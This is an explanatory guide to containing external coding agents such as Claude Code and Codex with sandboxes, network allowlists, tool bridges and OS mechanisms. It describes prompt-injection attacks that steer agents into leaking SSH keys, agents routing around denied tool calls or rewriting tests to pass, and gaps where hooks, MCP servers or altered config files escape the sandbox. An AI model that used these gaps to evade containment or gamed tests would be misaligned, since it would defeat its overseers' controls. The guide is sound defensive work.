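# Containing external coding agents: sandboxes, network allowlists and execution modes

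## What is an external coding agent, and why do the host's own checks not contain it?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that uses a language model to do programming work. It reads and edits files and runs commands until it has a result to return. Many people start agents themselves in a terminal, but other software can start them too. For example, a code editor may offer Claude Code in a side panel, and a build server may start Codex whenever somebody mentions it in a comment. The *host application*, or *host*, is the program that starts the agent and is responsible for what it may do, here the editor or server. The agent is *external* because a third party wrote it and the host does not run its inner workings.

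A company that builds its own agent can check every action before carrying it out, but a host that starts somebody else's agent mostly can't. The host has to contain the agent instead, which means limiting the files, servers and operating system functions that the program as a whole can use.

### Two ways to run the same loop

Every coding agent works through a *tool loop*. A language model only produces text, so it cannot run a command itself. It proposes an action (a *tool call*), and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. Each request to the service that runs the model is an *inference call*. The important fact for containment is whose program carries out the tool calls.

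In a native loop, the host's program does:

1. The host makes an inference call with the task and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, say, to run the test suite.
3. The host compares the action with its own rules, asks the user if the rules require it, and then either carries the action out or refuses.
4. The host sends the result back in another inference call, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without proposing anything.

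With an external agent, the host's part shrinks to the two ends:

1. The host starts the agent program and hands it the task.
2. The agent makes the inference calls, carries out the tool calls and feeds the results back to the model, as many times as the task takes.
3. While it works, the agent sends the host a stream of reports.
4. The agent returns a final result.

An *episode* is one task handled in this way, from handover to result. The Go package *externagent* (2026) lets a host drive another vendor's command-line agent. Its documentation describes a model as one request in and one response out, and an external agent as a loop that makes many model calls, tool calls and retries before it yields. The package's whole design is based on this distinction. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes Claude Code similarly, with turns that follow one another "without yielding control back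 to your code".

The host may still have excellent rules about which commands are acceptable, but the external agent's commands no longer pass through step 3 of the native loop, where the host would check them against those rules. Written instructions are a weak substitute. A host can add a standing instruction to the task ("never touch the deployment folder"), but the agent's built-in prompt outranks it, so *externagent* treats any such instruction as a request rather than a guarantee.

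### How a host starts one

The simplest way to use an external agent is to run its command-line program as a subprocess. *externagent* starts Codex in non-interactive mode, writes the task to its standard input, reads JSON lines as the episode runs, and reads the final message from a file. By default, the subprocess has the permissions of the account that started it, so the agent can read any file that account can read, such as a developer's SSH keys.

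Calling an external agent through a software development kit (SDK) makes it look more like a native loop than it is. A programmer imports Anthropic's Agent SDK as a library and calls a function, but the SDK then starts its bundled copy of the Claude Code program as a separate process. The host's code receives typed messages: one when the session opens, one for each model response (with any tool calls in it), one for each tool result, and one at the end with the final text, token usage and cost. The host can cap the number of turns or the money spent, which limits how long an episode runs but doesn't restrict what the agent does during it.

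Editors increasingly use a common protocol to avoid writing a separate integration for each agent. The main example in this literature is the Agent Client Protocol (ACP). The editor launches the agent as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output. Setup requires only a settings entry. Pydantic, which makes a Python framework for agents, shows one for the Zed editor with a command, its arguments and an environment variable holding the model key. The editor then sends a prompt, and the agent sends progress updates and may request permissions from the user.

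Under version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol, agents run tool calls themselves. They *should* report them and *may* ask permission first, which in technical standards means that reporting is recommended and asking is optional. An agent can therefore follow the protocol fully and still run a command without asking the user. If the user picks "allow always", the agent stores that decision, applies it and stops asking. Tools that the user has connected to the editor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a program offers tools to an agent, also usually bypass the editor, because the editor passes on the connection details and the agent connects directly.

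Version 1 of the Agent Client Protocol let an editor offer to read files, write files and run commands on the agent's behalf, which would have let the editor check each action. Few editors did so. In June 2026 Ben Brandt, a lead maintainer of the protocol, proposed removing these methods from version 2. He argued that few clients other than code editors could offer them, support among editors was mixed, and most agents used their own tools. The version 2 draft leaves the editor with permission requests and a stream of updates, including terminal output that it can display but not control. An editor can still offer its own file tools through an MCP server. This design is deliberate. The designers list "Trusted" among the protocol's principles and explain that it suits a user talking to a model that the user trusts. A host can therefore use the protocol to show an agent's work, but should not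 rely on it to contain the agent.

The last common route is a job on a continuous integration (CI) server, which builds and tests code automatically. In the setup described in GitLab's *External agents*, a user mentions a service account in an issue or merge request, and GitLab starts a pipeline that runs Claude Code or Codex. The agent responds with a ready-to-merge change or a comment, and nobody needs to watch it work. GitLab warns that its scanning for malicious prompts does not cover external agents, that the model provider manages the security controls, that data goes to that provider, and that external agents get less network isolation than GitLab's own agents.

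### One small task, call by call

In an invented example that follows the pattern of a session in Anthropic's documentation, a host asks Claude Code to fix a failing test in a Python repository. The code formats a report. It has a bug, and it also needs one package that is missing from the machine, `tabulate`, from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The host uses the SDK and reads every message in the stream.

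| Call | Who makes it | What reaches the host |
|---|---|---|
| Start Claude Code with the task | Host | Everything |
| Inference call 1: the task and the tool definitions | Claude Code | The model's reply, as Claude Code reports it |
| Run `pytest`, which fails because `tabulate` is missing | Claude Code | The command and its printed output |
| Load and run the repository's test code | `pytest` | Only what `pytest` prints |
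| Inference call 2 | Claude Code | The reported reply |
| Run `pip install tabulate` | Claude Code | The command and its printed output |
| Look up the package on PyPI and download it | `pip` | Only what `pip` prints |
| Run `pytest` again; one assertion fails | Claude Code | The command and its printed output |
| Inference call 3 | Claude Code | The reported reply |
| Read `report.py` and `test_report.py` | Claude Code | The file names and contents |
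| Inference call 4 | Claude Code | The reported reply |
| Edit `report.py` and run `pytest`, which passes | Claude Code | The edit, the command and its output |
| Inference call 5 | Claude Code | The reported reply |
| Return the result | Claude Code | Final text, token usage, cost and session ID |

That makes five inference calls and seven tool calls, and the host made none of them. It made one call, the first in the table. (The second and third runs of `pytest` execute the repository's code just as the first did; the table lists that only once.)

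A host that reads the stream learns a good deal, but almost all of it is the agent's own account. *externagent* sorts what its records contain into three tiers. An *enforced* action went through the host's own checkpoint. An *attested* action is in the record because the agent reported it. An *unobserved* action happened where the host has no view, and the record marks the gap. In the table above, nothing is enforced, and the seven tool calls are attested. The inference calls are unobserved, since they travel straight from Claude Code to Anthropic and only the reported replies come back to the host. The download and the test code are best classed as unobserved too.

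The SDK lets a host improve on this with *hooks*, functions in the host's own process that Claude Code calls at set points. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it. A host can also supply a function that approves or denies any tool call its rules do not already cover. A host should probably use these checks, but they have two limits. Claude Code has to call the hook, so the check depends on the program it is meant to restrain. The hook also receives only the proposed command, such as `pytest`, and no information about what the command will do.

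*externagent* goes further. It starts Codex with native writes and commands denied, and gives it replacement tools through an MCP server that the host runs on the same machine. Each tool call then passes through the host's checkpoint, much as in a native loop, and counts as enforced. This requires Codex to have the right switches, and the package refuses to start a version that lacks them. It does not rely on those switches, however. It treats the agent as untrusted and also puts an operating-system boundary around the whole process.

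### What can go wrong

The best-known threat is *prompt injection*. A model receives the user's instructions and the files it reads as one body of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Someone who can place a sentence in a code comment, a README or an error message may be able to steer the agent. In the example, Claude Code reads at least six pieces of text that the host did not write: two source files, the output of three test runs, and the output of `pip`. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lists what an agent might do after a successful injection, including altering system files, leaking SSH keys and downloading malware.

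Mistakes need no attacker. A model may misread a path and delete the wrong directory, or run a migration against the wrong database. Long episodes add a problem of their own. When a conversation approaches the model's limit, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive. A user who began with "leave the billing module alone" could find that the later part of the episode ran without that sentence. (Anthropic's advice is to put lasting rules in a project file that Claude Code includes with every request.)

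Malicious dependencies are another risk. When `pytest` imports `tabulate`, the package's code runs with the agent's permissions. If the model gets the package name slightly wrong and an attacker has registered that name, or if an attacker has taken over the real package, hostile code runs on the machine. This can happen even when nobody has injected instructions and the model is doing what the user wanted.

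The last threat is an agent that exceeds its scope to finish a task. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a host denies a tool call, Claude receives the refusal as a result and typically tries a different approach. Users usually want this, but it also means that if the host blocks one route by name, the model will probably look for another. If `pip` cannot reach PyPI, the model might copy the package from a neighbouring project, fetch it from an unofficial mirror, or rewrite the test so that it no longer needs the package. Some of these workarounds are harmless and some are not, and a list of forbidden commands is unlikely to cover them all. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) raises the related difficulty that agents using MCP can call new tools at runtime without a human choosing them.

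The four threats have very different causes, and a host often cannot tell which one it is facing. It does not always need to, because each threat can do damage outside the project only through a process that opens a file or network connection the task did not require. Limiting which files and connections a process can open therefore works whatever the cause.

### Why approval is not enough

The traditional safeguard is an approval prompt, where a person approves or rejects each command before the agent runs it. Claude Code works this way by default for most operations. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based on the command's text and, in one mode, a classifier's judgement of whether it is safe. The weakness is that approval does not limit what the command does once it is running.

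The prompt for the first command in the example shows only `pytest`, which any reasonable developer would approve. But `pytest` runs whatever code is in the repository's test files. If one of those files reads the developer's SSH keys and sends them to a server abroad, the developer has in effect approved that too, without seeing it. `pip install tabulate` has the same problem. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help much, because it doesn't show what the command will run.

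Anthropic's engineers describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. A CI job may have no user to approve anything. A classifier isn't subject to fatigue and is a sensible addition for unattended work, but it evaluates the same text at the same moment as a user would. Anthropic calls its classifier a "per-action control, not an isolation boundary".

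A *sandbox* applies later, when a command runs, and is enforced outside the agent's own code. It restricts the files, network and system functions that a process and its children can use. The operating system usually enforces these restrictions, through mechanisms that differ between macOS, Linux and Windows. When the test file tries to open the SSH keys, the operating system blocks the attempt, regardless of who approved `pytest`, what the model intended, or whether the request came from `pytest` itself or a program it started.

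Network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called *egress*. It is usually controlled with a *network allowlist*, which lists the destinations that traffic may reach and blocks all others. In the example, the list could contain only the service that runs the model and the servers from which `pip` downloads packages. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent with open egress can send out any secret it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can tamper with its surroundings until it regains network access. This seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of any product that offers only one of the two.

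Someone still has to review and approve the agent's changes, because a sandbox cannot distinguish a good edit from a bad one. If Claude Code "fixes" the test by deleting the assertion, the operating system will allow it, since the agent has permission to write to that file. Sandboxing lets the reviewer spend more attention on the result and less on a long series of commands whose effects the approval prompts could not show.

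A sandbox may be unavailable because a required component is missing or the machine's settings forbid it. A host *fails closed* if it then refuses to run the agent, and *fails open* if it runs the agent unprotected. By default, the built-in sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code fails open with an on-screen warning, but a setting makes Claude Code refuse to run instead. *externagent* fails closed and will not launch an episode on a machine that cannot provide the containment it requires. Claude Code's default is understandable in a tool for individual developers, who can read the warning, but it suits a host badly. If a host has turned off approval prompts because it relies on the sandbox, failing open means the agent runs without either protection.

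## Which parts of the agent have to be inside the boundary?

An external coding agent does more than run shell commands. Claude Code also reads and edits files with built-in tools, which run inside its own process. It starts MCP servers as separate programs, sends inference calls, and runs *command hooks*, which are shell commands that a user or project has attached to events such as the end of an edit. A sandbox can enclose all of this or only part of it, so a host needs to check which parts an agent's sandbox covers.

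There are four common places to put the boundary:

- The agent sandboxes the shell commands it runs (a *command sandbox*).
- The host puts the whole agent process inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine (a *process sandbox*).
- The host turns off the agent's own tools and offers replacements (a *tool bridge*).
- The agent's loop runs on another company's servers, and only the tool calls run on a machine the host controls (a *remote loop*).

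### The agent sandboxes its own commands

In the last section's example, Claude Code runs the failing test with `pytest`. If its built-in sandbox is on, the operating system restricts `pytest` and every process it starts. When Claude then edits `report.py`, it uses a built-in tool, which the sandbox does not restrict. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that tools such as Read, Edit and WebFetch run inside the Claude Code process, where permission rules limit the paths and web domains they can use. MCP servers and command hooks run as separate processes with no restrictions.

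Anthropic points out that the built-in tools do not start arbitrary code. That is a fair reason to treat them differently, because an editing tool does one thing and Claude Code can check the path first. The host's safety then depends on Claude Code checking it correctly. The same reasoning does not apply to MCP servers and hooks, because either can be any program.

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the working directory and its subdirectories, but it can read almost the whole computer. A hostile test file could therefore read the developer's SSH keys, and only the network limits would stop it from sending them anywhere. To block the read, someone has to add a rule, such as one that denies read access to the home directory but allows it for the project.

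OpenAI's Codex draws the line a little differently. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes limits that apply to Codex's built-in file operations as well as to the commands it starts, and tools such as `git`, package managers and test runners inherit them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the defaults for local work:

- Codex can write to the *workspace*, which consists of the directory where the user started it and temporary directories such as `/tmp`.
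- Commands have no network access.
- Within the workspace, `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` stay read-only, along with everything beneath them.

Codex can read as widely as Claude Code. OpenAI says this default mode lets it read files almost anywhere. If the folder is not under version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, presumably because its edits would be hard to undo.

Codex also has a newer way to set these limits, still in beta, called *permission profiles*, which are named policies that combine file and network rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: `:read-only`, `:workspace`, and `:danger-full-access`, which removes the local sandbox. Users can also write their own, such as a profile that makes the project writable, keeps one settings folder read-only, and hides every file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. A rule for a narrower path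 overrides a rule for a broader one. If two rules name the same path, "deny" overrides "write" and "write" overrides "read".

Permission profiles govern only commands that run on the user's machine. MCP servers, connected apps, and tools that operate a browser or desktop have separate controls. For MCP, the main control is an approval prompt, which Codex always shows when the server labels a tool as destructive. This rule helps when the server labels its tools accurately, but it doesn't cover a destructive tool whose label is missing.

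Codex covers file edits more firmly than Claude Code does, but both leave MCP servers outside the boundary. Anthropic says its command sandbox is not sufficient on its own for fully unattended runs.

### The host sandboxes the whole process

A process sandbox avoids these gaps by starting the agent inside the boundary, so the same limits apply to everything the agent does or starts. Anthropic publishes a *sandbox runtime* for this, a small program that launches another program under restrictions. The command `srt claude` starts Claude Code this way. The runtime uses the same operating-system mechanisms as the built-in sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux), but it also restricts file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. A container or virtual machine covers the same parts but takes more work to set up.

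An MCP server runs inside the sandbox only if the agent starts it. If the agent connects over the network to a server already running elsewhere, the sandbox can block the connection but cannot restrict what the server does. A process sandbox also does not restrict what inference calls contain. Anthropic notes that prompts and any files Claude reads still go to the company that runs the model.

The main drawback is that one boundary has to be wide enough for everything the agent needs. To run Claude Code under the sandbox runtime, a host has to allow:

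- writes to the project, to a directory for temporary files, and to Claude Code's own configuration
- network access to the service that runs the model, and to two further Anthropic domains if the user signs in with an account instead of an API key

`pytest` gets all of this as well. Under a command sandbox, `pytest` could have no network access while Claude Code, running outside the sandbox, stayed connected to its model. OpenAI similarly warns that when Codex runs in a container with its inner sandbox turned off, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. It advises using this setup only with trusted repositories.

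One remedy is to use both, with a process sandbox around the agent and the agent's command sandbox inside it to limit each command more tightly. Anthropic and OpenAI both support this, but it fails in containers that block the system features the inner sandbox needs. In those containers, Claude Code has to use a weaker version of its sandbox, and OpenAI advises relying on the container to isolate Codex.

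Companies sometimes try to standardise on a process sandbox by adding a container definition to each repository. Anthropic calls this a convention rather than an enforcement boundary, because Claude Code will also run outside the container. This is less of a problem for a host application, which starts the agent and so controls where it runs.

### The host replaces the agent's tools

A process sandbox limits what the agent can reach, but it does not bring individual actions back to the host for checking. A tool bridge does. The example here is *externagent*, the Go package from the last section, which belongs to an open-source project called Flynn. One episode with Codex works like this:

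1. The host starts an MCP server, the bridge, on the machine's loopback address, which other machines cannot reach. It also creates a secret token so that other programs on the same machine cannot use the bridge.
2. The host starts Codex with a read-only sandbox and with native approvals denied, so that Codex cannot edit a file or gain wider access by asking for it. It passes the token in an environment variable, which keeps the token out of the machine's list of running commands.
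3. The model decides to edit `report.py`. Codex's own tools cannot do this, so Codex calls the bridge's editing tool.
4. The host checks the call against the permissions for this run. If the call passes, the host makes the edit and records it.
5. The result goes back to Codex, and Codex passes it to the model.

If the user halts the run, the host refuses any further calls and kills the Codex process.

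This gives the host control over file edits. It can refuse an edit to the deployment folder, ask the user about it, or log it. The host has less control over shell commands because it still sees only `pytest`, so the command needs its own sandbox. According to the project's README, ionalpha's *Flynn* (2026) runs commands in a sandbox with a read-only view of the machine and a filter on system calls.

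The bridge also needs a process sandbox around Codex, in case Codex ignores its own switches. The package's documentation says in one place that the host pins Codex's sandbox to read-only, and in another that Codex's sandbox is bypassed and is not the boundary. The design makes sense either way, because *externagent* runs Codex inside a second sandbox, where the operating system blocks direct file writes and network access is limited to the model provider and the bridge.

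Inference calls bypass the bridge and go straight from Codex to OpenAI. Hooks and any other MCP servers the user has set up would also bypass the host's check, so a host that builds a bridge should start the agent with a clean configuration.

There is little evidence that all this works. Flynn is a small project, and Codex is the only agent with a documented adapter. The documented version of *externagent* is 0.1.2, from July 2026. The Go package index lists no other package that imports it and shows that the latest version of Flynn no longer contains it. The README mentions containment tests, but the project runs them itself, and nobody seems to have published an independent test. *externagent* is better treated as a well-explained design than as a component to depend on.

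OpenAI describes a demonstration that uses part of this idea. It is called Relay, and it is a dashboard for shipping operations with invented data. Codex works inside it through the application's own MCP tools, and a person approves consequential actions. A host that copies this pattern gets a checkpoint for its own tools, but the checkpoint covers everything the agent does only if the host also removes the agent's native tools.

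### The loop runs elsewhere

With a remote loop, the host does not run the agent program at all. Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the loop. By default Anthropic also runs the tools, in its own cloud sandboxes, but customers can move that part to their own machines. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, which covers a feature still in beta, describes the process:

1. The customer creates a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
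2. A *worker*, a program on the customer's machine, takes the session from the queue and downloads the files it needs.
3. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers and requests a tool call.
4. The worker runs the call and posts the result back, and the last two steps repeat until the task is done.

The worker only makes outgoing connections, so the customer does not have to open the machine to the internet. The host also controls the program that carries out the tool calls, which is unusual for an external agent. Anthropic supplies ready-made workers, but a customer can write one that checks every call before running it.

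With self-hosted sandboxes, Anthropic's boundary stops at the customer's sandbox, according to its *Security model*. The customer has to harden the machine, restrict its network access and keep tool calls apart from one another, and Anthropic does not inspect the result. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says the worker can run tool calls directly in its working directory or start a fresh container for each session. Running them directly is easier, but a tool call then has all the worker's permissions unless the customer restricts the worker. A host that wants containment should use a container per session and limit what the container can reach.

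A remote loop does not keep all data inside the customer's network either. When Claude reads `report.py`, the file's contents go to Anthropic as a tool result so that the model can use them. Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature, says that "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter, which is true of the repository as a whole but not of the contents of files that Claude reads. A company whose rules forbid any source code from leaving its network could not use the feature in this form.

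Anthropic's side connects to MCP servers, either over the public internet or through a tunnel into the customer's network. To keep a server's calls inside the sandbox, the customer can wrap the server as tools that the worker offers.

### Coverage compared

| Part of the agent | Command sandbox | Process sandbox | Tool bridge | Remote loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside | The host checks each one, then has to sandbox it | The worker runs them in whatever sandbox the host builds |
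| File edits | Inside for Codex; outside for Claude Code, where permission rules apply | Inside | The host checks each one | The worker makes them, under the same limits |
| MCP servers | Outside | Inside if the agent starts them | The host checks calls to the bridge; other servers bypass it | Outside, unless the worker offers them as tools |
| Hooks | Outside for Claude Code | Inside | Bypass the bridge; need a process sandbox | The host runs no agent program that could start them |
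| Inference calls | Outside | Inside; the host can limit their destination | Bypass the bridge; need a process sandbox | Stay on the vendor's servers |

For most hosts, a process sandbox is the place to start because it is the only option that covers every row on its own. A tool bridge is worth adding when the host needs to approve or record individual edits. A remote loop suits a company that would rather secure a worker than an agent program and can accept sending data to the vendor.

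### Should a host rely on the agent's own sandbox?

There is a good case for the command sandbox because people will use it, and many of them would otherwise run an agent with no sandbox at all. On macOS it needs no installation, and on Linux it needs one or two packages and sometimes a change to a security setting. Codex turns its sandbox on by default. Developers keep their own machine, editor and tools, and they see fewer approval prompts. The command sandbox is also the only kind of isolation that Claude Code can enforce itself, so an administrator can require it across a company through centrally managed settings.

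The command sandbox does restrict commands once it is running, but the agent program sets it up. The host therefore has to trust the program it is trying to contain to choose the right limits, apply them to every command, and report accurately that it did so. In *externagent*'s terms, the host's record would be attested rather than enforced.

Settings can also change the boundary without the host noticing. Claude Code merges the lists of writable paths from its settings files, so a user or a project can add to the list the host supplied. In Codex, if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally ignores the permission profile the host selected and uses the older settings instead. Both products have managed settings that prevent some of this, but the host has to know about them and keep up as they change. Both also have settings that let chosen commands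 run unsandboxed.

Ease of setup matters less to a host than to an individual. Anthropic rates the effort of setting up its sandbox runtime as "low", the same as for the command sandbox on Linux, and the runtime does not need Docker. It is a research preview, so its configuration format may change, but a host's developers have to handle each change only once for all their users. A host should therefore provide its own boundary and keep the agent's sandbox as a second layer inside it, because that sandbox can give `pytest` less access than the agent has.

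### Files that run later

All four placements restrict a process only while it runs, but other programs later use the files the agent produces. Suppose an injected instruction leads Claude to add a few harmful lines to a test file. Those lines can do very little inside the sandbox, but when a developer fetches the branch the next morning and runs `pytest` in an ordinary terminal, the same lines run with all of the developer's permissions. This doesn't require a sandbox escape, because the agent had permission to edit the test file.

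Some files are especially risky because programs run them or apply their settings automatically. These include shell startup files, Git commit hooks, build scripts, and the agent's own configuration. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session that can write to Claude Code's configuration can leave behind hooks, permission rules or MCP servers that run unsandboxed the next time Claude Code starts. The sandbox runtime's own files are also risky, so Anthropic recommends installing the runtime outside every directory the agent can write to.

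Vendors make the riskiest files read-only even inside a writable project. Codex protects the three folders mentioned earlier. Anthropic's runtime blocks writes to `.git/hooks`, `.mcp.json`, shell startup files and some of Claude Code's own folders. On macOS the runtime checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it builds its list of protected paths at launch, so it does not protect anything created later, such as a repository that the agent clones mid-session. The built-in list also leaves out some places from which Claude Code loads configuration, so the host has to block those itself.

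Even when the agent's loop runs remotely, it can read files that were altered inside the sandbox. Anthropic lets customers attach a *memory store*, a set of files that lasts between sessions, and mark it read-only. This setting protects the original, but a shell command can still alter the copy in the sandbox, and later tool calls in that session will read the altered text.

Read-only paths cannot solve the problem completely, because the agent has to edit source code and tests to be useful. The remaining protection has to come after those edits. A host can run the agent in a fresh container each time and keep only the changes to the project. It can also run the tests on the agent's branch in a sandbox with no access to passwords or deployment keys. Sandboxing the tests matters most on CI servers, which often run new code automatically before anybody has read it. A person should review changes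 to build scripts and configuration with particular care, even when the rest of the change looks routine.

### NVIDIA's list of controls

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, treats three controls for coding agents as mandatory and recommends six more. The team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, based this ranking on its own experience.

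| Control | Status | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Stolen data and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Files that run automatically later, and escapes from the sandbox |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Altered hooks, skills and MCP settings, which often run outside the sandbox |
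| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | An attacker exploring the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, if possible as a separate user | Recommended | Hooks and MCP startup scripts that run unrestricted |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel, for example in a virtual machine | Recommended | Attacks on the kernel that the sandbox and the machine would otherwise share |
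| Ask the user every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | One approval that covers many later actions |
| Supply secrets from outside, so that the agent never holds them | Recommended | Leaked passwords and keys |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | A build-up of code and secrets |

Claude Code's command sandbox does not meet NVIDIA's three mandatory controls by itself. NVIDIA requires the operating system to block writes outside the workspace, but Claude Code's editing tools are restricted only by its own permission rules. A process sandbox can meet all three controls. The control on configuration files is the strictest because NVIDIA does not allow an approval prompt to override it. Users should make any changes to those files by hand.

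NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor but does not require it. A host should probably treat the equivalent step, sandboxing the whole agent, as mandatory. Much of NVIDIA's advice assumes a developer who is present and can approve exceptions, while a host may run many episodes with nobody watching. NVIDIA's recommendation on repeated approval is stricter than current practice. Claude Code lets a user permanently approve a network destination, and the "allow always" option in the Agent Client Protocol does much the same for tool calls.

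NVIDIA suggests implementing the controls with four levels of access. First, the company lists critical files that stay blocked even if a user approves access. Second, the agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Third, the agent gets the specific exceptions its task needs, such as reading a single SSH key. Fourth, everything else is denied unless the user approves it case by case. A CI job has no user to ask, so everything at the fourth level is denied, and the host has to determine the exceptions before the agent starts.

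## How does the operating system hold the agent inside?

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to go through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, the memory and the network card. Each request to the kernel is a *system call*, and a sandbox changes which of these calls succeed. When `pytest` opens `test_report.py`, for example, it makes a system call with the file's path, and the kernel returns either the file or an error.

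### Linux: namespaces, Landlock and seccomp

*Namespaces* change what a process can see. Each namespace holds one kind of resource, and normally all the programs on a machine share the same ones. *Bubblewrap*, the small launcher that Claude Code and Codex use on Linux, starts a program in new namespaces:

- A *mount namespace* holds the layout of files and directories. In a new one, some directories can be read-only or missing.
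- A *network namespace* holds network devices and routes. A new one has no connection to the outside world.
- A *user namespace* holds user identities and privileges. Creating the other two normally takes administrator rights. Inside a new user namespace, bubblewrap has those rights over the new namespaces but gains none over the rest of the machine.

User namespaces cause the most trouble. They let ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that only administrators could use before, so some Linux distributions restrict them. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a security system called AppArmor stops bubblewrap from creating a user namespace. Anthropic gives users an AppArmor profile that exempts bubblewrap, while OpenAI gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's fix is better for a host because it keeps the restriction on all other programs.

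*Landlock* restricts file paths without namespaces or administrator rights, and it doesn't create a new view of the machine. A process gives the kernel a list of directories that it may read or write, and the kernel then refuses access to all others. Landlock works on Linux 5.13 and later, according to the documentation of *ai-jail*, a third-party sandboxing tool. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports and some communication between processes (Wang and Zheng, *Sandlock*, 2026), but not other network protocols such as UDP.

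*Seccomp* has the kernel run a short filter on every system call a program makes. The filter can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. It can block calls that a coding agent never needs, such as those that load new code into the kernel. However, the filter can read only the call's number and raw arguments, and a file path or server address is stored elsewhere in the program's memory. Seccomp can therefore block all internet connections, but on its own it cannot allow connections to one server and refuse the rest.

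Products combine these mechanisms and change the combination over time. In December 2025, Codex restricted file access with Landlock and network access with seccomp (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). It moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115 (OpenAI, *Windows*). Bubblewrap makes it easier to nest exceptions, such as a read-only `.git` folder in a writable project. This is awkward in Landlock because a rule that allows access to a directory also allows access to everything beneath it.

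### One launch, step by step

Suppose a host on Linux starts Claude Code on the repository with the failing test and puts the whole agent process in a sandbox. Details vary between products, but a typical launch goes like this:

1. The launcher creates new user, mount and network namespaces. It usually adds a process namespace too, so that the agent cannot see or interfere with other running programs.
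2. It mounts the machine's files read-only. Claude Code can then use Python, Git and the system libraries without being able to change them.
3. It mounts the project again on top, this time writable. Later mounts cover earlier ones, so the launcher can then make `.git/hooks` read-only and cover `~/.ssh` with an empty directory.
4. It leaves the network namespace with only a *loopback device*, which connects programs inside the namespace to each other.
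5. It attaches one channel to the outside. This is a *Unix socket*, a connection point that looks like a file and links programs on the same machine. A filtering proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, listens at the other end. Inside, a small relay program called `socat` passes traffic to the socket.
6. It gives up the privileges it needed for the earlier steps, sets a flag called `no_new_privs` so that the process cannot gain new ones, and installs the seccomp filter.
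7. It starts Claude Code.

The launcher starts the agent last so that none of the agent's code runs before the boundary is complete. It drops its privileges just before this step because it needs them until then to mount files.

If `pytest` later runs a hostile test file, `~/.ssh` will appear empty to the test code. The code can't alter the developer's shell startup file because the home directory is read-only. A direct connection to a server abroad fails because the namespace has no route to it, and `sudo` fails because of the flag. The code can still edit the project and send traffic to the proxy, so the rest of the network protection depends on which destinations the proxy allows.

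### Why child processes inherit the limits

On Linux, a process normally starts another program by making a copy of itself, which then loads the new program. The copy stays in the same namespaces and keeps the same Landlock rules and seccomp filters, even after it loads the new program. So if Claude Code starts a shell that starts `pytest`, which starts something else, all of them have the same limits. A process can add stricter Landlock rules or seccomp filters later, but it cannot remove the existing ones.

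Some programs, including `sudo`, normally run with administrator rights regardless of who starts them, which leaves a gap in this scheme. With the `no_new_privs` flag set, they start with only the permissions of the process that launched them.

Inheritance covers only the programs the agent starts. A sandboxed process might send a request to a program already running outside the sandbox, which would act with its own permissions. For example, the `docker` command passes requests to a background service that usually has full control of the machine. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket would effectively give sandboxed commands access to the whole system. Claude Code's sandbox is incompatible with `docker`, and Anthropic suggests listing `docker` as a command to run outside it. That may be reasonable for a developer who approves each use, but a host that relies on containment should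 not make the same exception.

### macOS: Seatbelt profiles

On macOS, a sandboxed program sees the same files and network as every other program. *Seatbelt*, the sandbox built into the system, checks each operation against a *profile*, which is a text file of rules. For the example, a profile could:

- allow reads in general but deny them in `~/.ssh`
- allow writes only in the project and a temporary directory
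- deny all network connections except to the local port where the proxy listens

macOS applies the profile when the program starts, and child processes inherit it. The host needs no administrator rights, and it can write a different profile for every episode. Codex generates its profiles dynamically, according to Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

The main concern is how long Seatbelt will remain usable in this way. The *ai-jail* documentation describes `sandbox-exec`, the command that applies a profile, as a legacy interface. Claude Code and Codex both depend on Seatbelt, and a host that does the same should test each new macOS version before its users upgrade.

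### Windows: restricted tokens and separate accounts

Windows has no built-in equivalent that suits a coding agent. When Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. The team rejected three existing Windows features:

- *AppContainer* isolates an app that declares in advance what it needs. A coding agent may need any compiler, package manager or script.
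- *Windows Sandbox* opens a disposable virtual machine. Codex has to work with the user's own files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include this feature.
- *Integrity levels* stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To let Codex edit a project, OpenAI would have had to mark the project as low-trust, and every other low-trust program on the machine could then have edited it too.

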